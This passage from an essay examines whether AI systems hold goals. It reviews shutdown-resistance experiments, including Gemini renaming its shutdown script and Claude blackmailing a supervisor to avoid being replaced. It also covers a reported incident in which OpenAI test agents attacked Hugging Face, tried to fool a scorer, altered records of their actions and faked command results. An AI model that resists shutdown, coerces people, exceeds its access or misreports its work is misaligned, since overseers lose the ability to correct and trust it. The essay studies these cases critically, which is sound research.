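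An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it resisted in 67 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

A desire to survive would explain the resistance, but so would a desire to finish the maths. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tried to separate the two. They told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep fetching problems until there were none left and then submit its answers. The third time it fetched one, it learned that the next request would shut it down, so a model that obeyed would never submit anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant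 only if the model's very next step was to make that request. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
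| Nothing in advance, with shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

This measure is stricter than Palisade's because it counts a model that first saved its answers as failing to comply. But some of the failures in the second row were more serious. Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission needed to run it.

The last row is the strongest evidence here against a desire to survive. A model with that desire should resist even after finishing its work, while a model that only wants to finish would then have no reason to resist. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of this version.

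The threat of being wiped is a weaker test than it looks, because the instructions already made it very clear that Gemini should put shutdown first, and this could have outweighed a mild preference for survival. Adding the threat to the version with 84 per cent compliance would have been more revealing, since a small effect might have shown there. Complete compliance in 1,000 runs also cannot rule out rare exceptions. A model that disobeyed in 0.3 per cent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 runs without disobeying.

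Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion about the task. In 89 per cent of the failures in the second row, that reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the comments below the post, a reader objected that the instruction to comply was not very ambiguous, since a student told by a teacher to let people take their pen during a quiz wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that Gemini's situation was more like an escape room where an announcement warns players that taking the key will end the game early, and that many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

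Another critic thought we should expect this resistance from any system that reasons about means and ends. Staying switched on is *instrumentally convergent*, meaning that it helps with almost any goal, so a capable model will tend to avoid shutdown unless it gives more weight to an instruction to allow it. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal taken from an instruction is much less worrying than one a model carries from one context to the next, because the user can override the instruction with a sentence. The critic replied that the danger is about the same if the model concludes in each new session that staying on is useful.

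Both sides can accept the figures in the table. They disagree about whether a sentence will still be enough when models work on longer tasks, which an experiment with easy maths problems can't settle. One reader suggested giving a model its goal through training instead of an instruction, and the researcher expected this to produce stronger resistance. Thorstad points out that a model may also have goals that staying on would frustrate, such as respecting what people want, so it may not try to survive even if survival would help it achieve another goal.

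Ambiguous instructions can't explain every case. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues that Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that most models still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same goals. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

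Imitation is a more serious rival explanation here, because an affair, a deadline and a threat make a familiar thriller plot that the system could simply be continuing. A researcher could test this by keeping the shutdown but replacing the affair with equally strong but much duller leverage, such as control over an invoice that the supervisor needs paid.

### What the OpenAI agents were looking for

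In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Nobody had set up the attack as an experiment on motives, so they had to infer them from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

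Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by other means.

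This false belief explains otherwise baffling behaviour. Agents that already had the right answer looked for ways to fool a check that did not exist. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flags, believing that a flag in a transcript would give them away. Others tried to alter the records of what they had done. Nobody could have predicted this from the real scoring rule alone, just as nobody could predict the vote of a woman who misheard the chair from only what he had said.

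Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents joined the attack because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found these reasons in their transcripts:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
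| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the most common reasons, so these counts can't show which one led them to act. The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent of them and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

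They did not have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that made the classifications, was also one of the two models whose instances had joined the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The agents also do not provide independent evidence, because about 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a single research model and could easily share a mistake or a way of talking.

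A researcher could separate the motives by giving some agents the scorer's code and others the solutions, and seeing which group lost interest in Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover this and try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs.

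The nearest thing to such a test happened by accident. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test programs, and sent other agents to look for a link. They found none, and the coordinating agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if it wanted the link, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have used up its budget.

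Ambiguous instructions explain the attack less well than they explain the maths runs, because the agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness. The investigators found many agents that wrote that the attack was outside their task and none that decided it was intended. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Still, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

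The agents also did not try to pass by any means necessary. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this was social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

Some observers were more struck by the agents' apparent altruism. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, remarks on their "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. Some agents did run experiments that were likely to end their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. But many of them thought they had already spoiled their transcripts by seeing a flag, so they thought they were giving up little. The evidence of altruism would be stronger if agents that still expected to pass had volunteered as readily. The investigators do report that agents often shared discoveries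 with no clear benefit to themselves, and they noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Much of this evidence comes from what the models wrote while they reasoned. People can be wrong about their own motives, as Davidson's poisoner may be, and a model's account of its reasons can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but internally it had used a different method.

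A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If developers reward reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to write it without changing what it does. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. They suggest this may be why the agents tampered with records of their actions but seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. If so, the agents' reasoning is better evidence than it might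 have been, but it may still be incomplete.

Even the records of the agents' actions were not entirely reliable, because agents had faked commands or results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, however.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for suggesting an explanation than for confirming one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini's reasoning to form the hypothesis that it was trying to finish the maths, then tested this by changing the instructions and the timing of the shutdown.

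### Chimpanzees and interpreters

In the 1970s several groups of researchers taught apes to use signs. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and some people thought she had invented a name for it. She may only have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences, but video recordings showed that Nim was often repeating what his teachers had just signed.

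Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals that conflict with what people want, has made mistakes similar to those of earlier research on ape language. In their view, researchers in both fields have too readily attributed human traits to other agents, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for.

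The shutdown research partly answers this criticism, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda followed up a striking result with controls. The criticism applies more to METR's investigation, because an AI model picked out many of the anecdotes. But AI researchers can run a model a thousand times and change one sentence, whereas Terrace could not exactly repeat a session with Nim.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are more willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to AI systems. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), they approach the question through interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. An interpretationist can say that the OpenAI agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, because that belief makes sense of more of what they did than any other interpretation. She can also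 deny that Gemini wanted to survive, because a system that wanted to survive would still resist after the maths was finished.

She still has to decide whether to interpret the research model as a whole or each run of it separately. If she ascribes a single set of goals to the model, she can't easily explain why one run proposed an email that another blocked. If she ascribes separate beliefs and goals to each run, she can explain the difference, perhaps by what each had read.

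O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, requires more than this of an intentional agent. She suggests that it must be able to get round obstacles, revise its information rationally, and have desires or something like them. The OpenAI agents seem to have done the first two. For example, when their isolated computing environments kept resetting, some of them blamed memory errors, but dropped this idea as other agents reported counterexamples.

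O'Brien also requires some independence from desires that come from biology or a designer. She imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on it. The designer no longer determines which happens, but it is still unclear whether the computer controls what it does. It is similarly unclear for language models, which usually generate each word partly at random. Many philosophers think that control consists in the right internal states causing and guiding behaviour. If they are right, finding out whether a system has control requires looking inside it as well as at what it does.

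### Reading beliefs from the inside

David Chalmers (2025) proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers describe a system's internal workings in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes towards a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. One of his goals is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of the relevant attitudes in a system.

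Finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to show what it believes. If features for Dallas and Texas are active, the model might believe that Dallas is in Texas, doubt it, or be reading a question about it. Williams and colleagues list as an open problem how internal states representing objects and properties combine into states representing facts. A log of a system's thoughts would also have to show what attitude the system takes towards each supposed fact.

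Even if a probe can separate true statements from false ones, it may not have found beliefs. It might be detecting which statements sound like a textbook. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy.* It generally matches the truth on subjects the model knows about.
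- *Coherence.* It fits together logically, so that a model which accepts a statement does not also accept its denial.
- *Uniformity.* It works in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- *Use.* It affects what the model does.

The accuracy condition allows some beliefs to be false, as the agents' belief about the scorer was. Suppose researchers found a state in one of those agents that seemed to represent this belief. The belief explained why the agent did not submit the flag it already had, warned newcomers and altered its records, so reversing the state should make the agent submit the flag and stop the other two behaviors.

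A reader of the DeepMind post suggested a similar search for a direction in o3's activations that represents avoiding shutdown, and then checking whether instructions to refuse shutdown increase activity along it. But the activity might increase only because the instructions contain words about refusing. The researchers would also have to change the activity directly and check whether o3 behaved differently in tasks whose instructions mentioned neither shutdown nor refusal.

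### Traits that carry over between tasks

Researchers have already done experiments of this kind on traits. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on examples of insecure computer code, after which it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), describes an internal feature that became more active in models trained this way and was associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening the feature produced malicious answers, and weakening it reduced them.

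Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as flattering agreement with the user (*Persona Vectors*, 2025). When further training shifted the activations along one of these directions, the size of the shift predicted how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. Christina Lu and colleagues identified a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). Pushing models away from that role made them more likely to adopt other identities. Their behaviour was more stable when their activations were kept within a normal range.

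These measurements let researchers detect a malicious persona separately from the answer it is supposed to explain, which makes "it gave a malicious answer because it has a malicious persona" informative. Without them, the explanation could be as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because of its dormitive virtue. Still, a trait is less specific than a goal. Knowing that a model has a malicious persona doesn't tell us which of two harmful results it would choose, or whether it would try another method if its first one stopped working.

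The persona research also suggests that imitation and goals can both explain the same behavior. A person who picks up an ambition from novels still has the ambition. A model could learn from stories to play a character who fears being switched off, and go on avoiding shutdown in situations that don't resemble any story. Imitation would then explain where the goal came from. If the model resisted shutdown only in situations that resembled a story, there would be much less reason to say that it wanted to survive.
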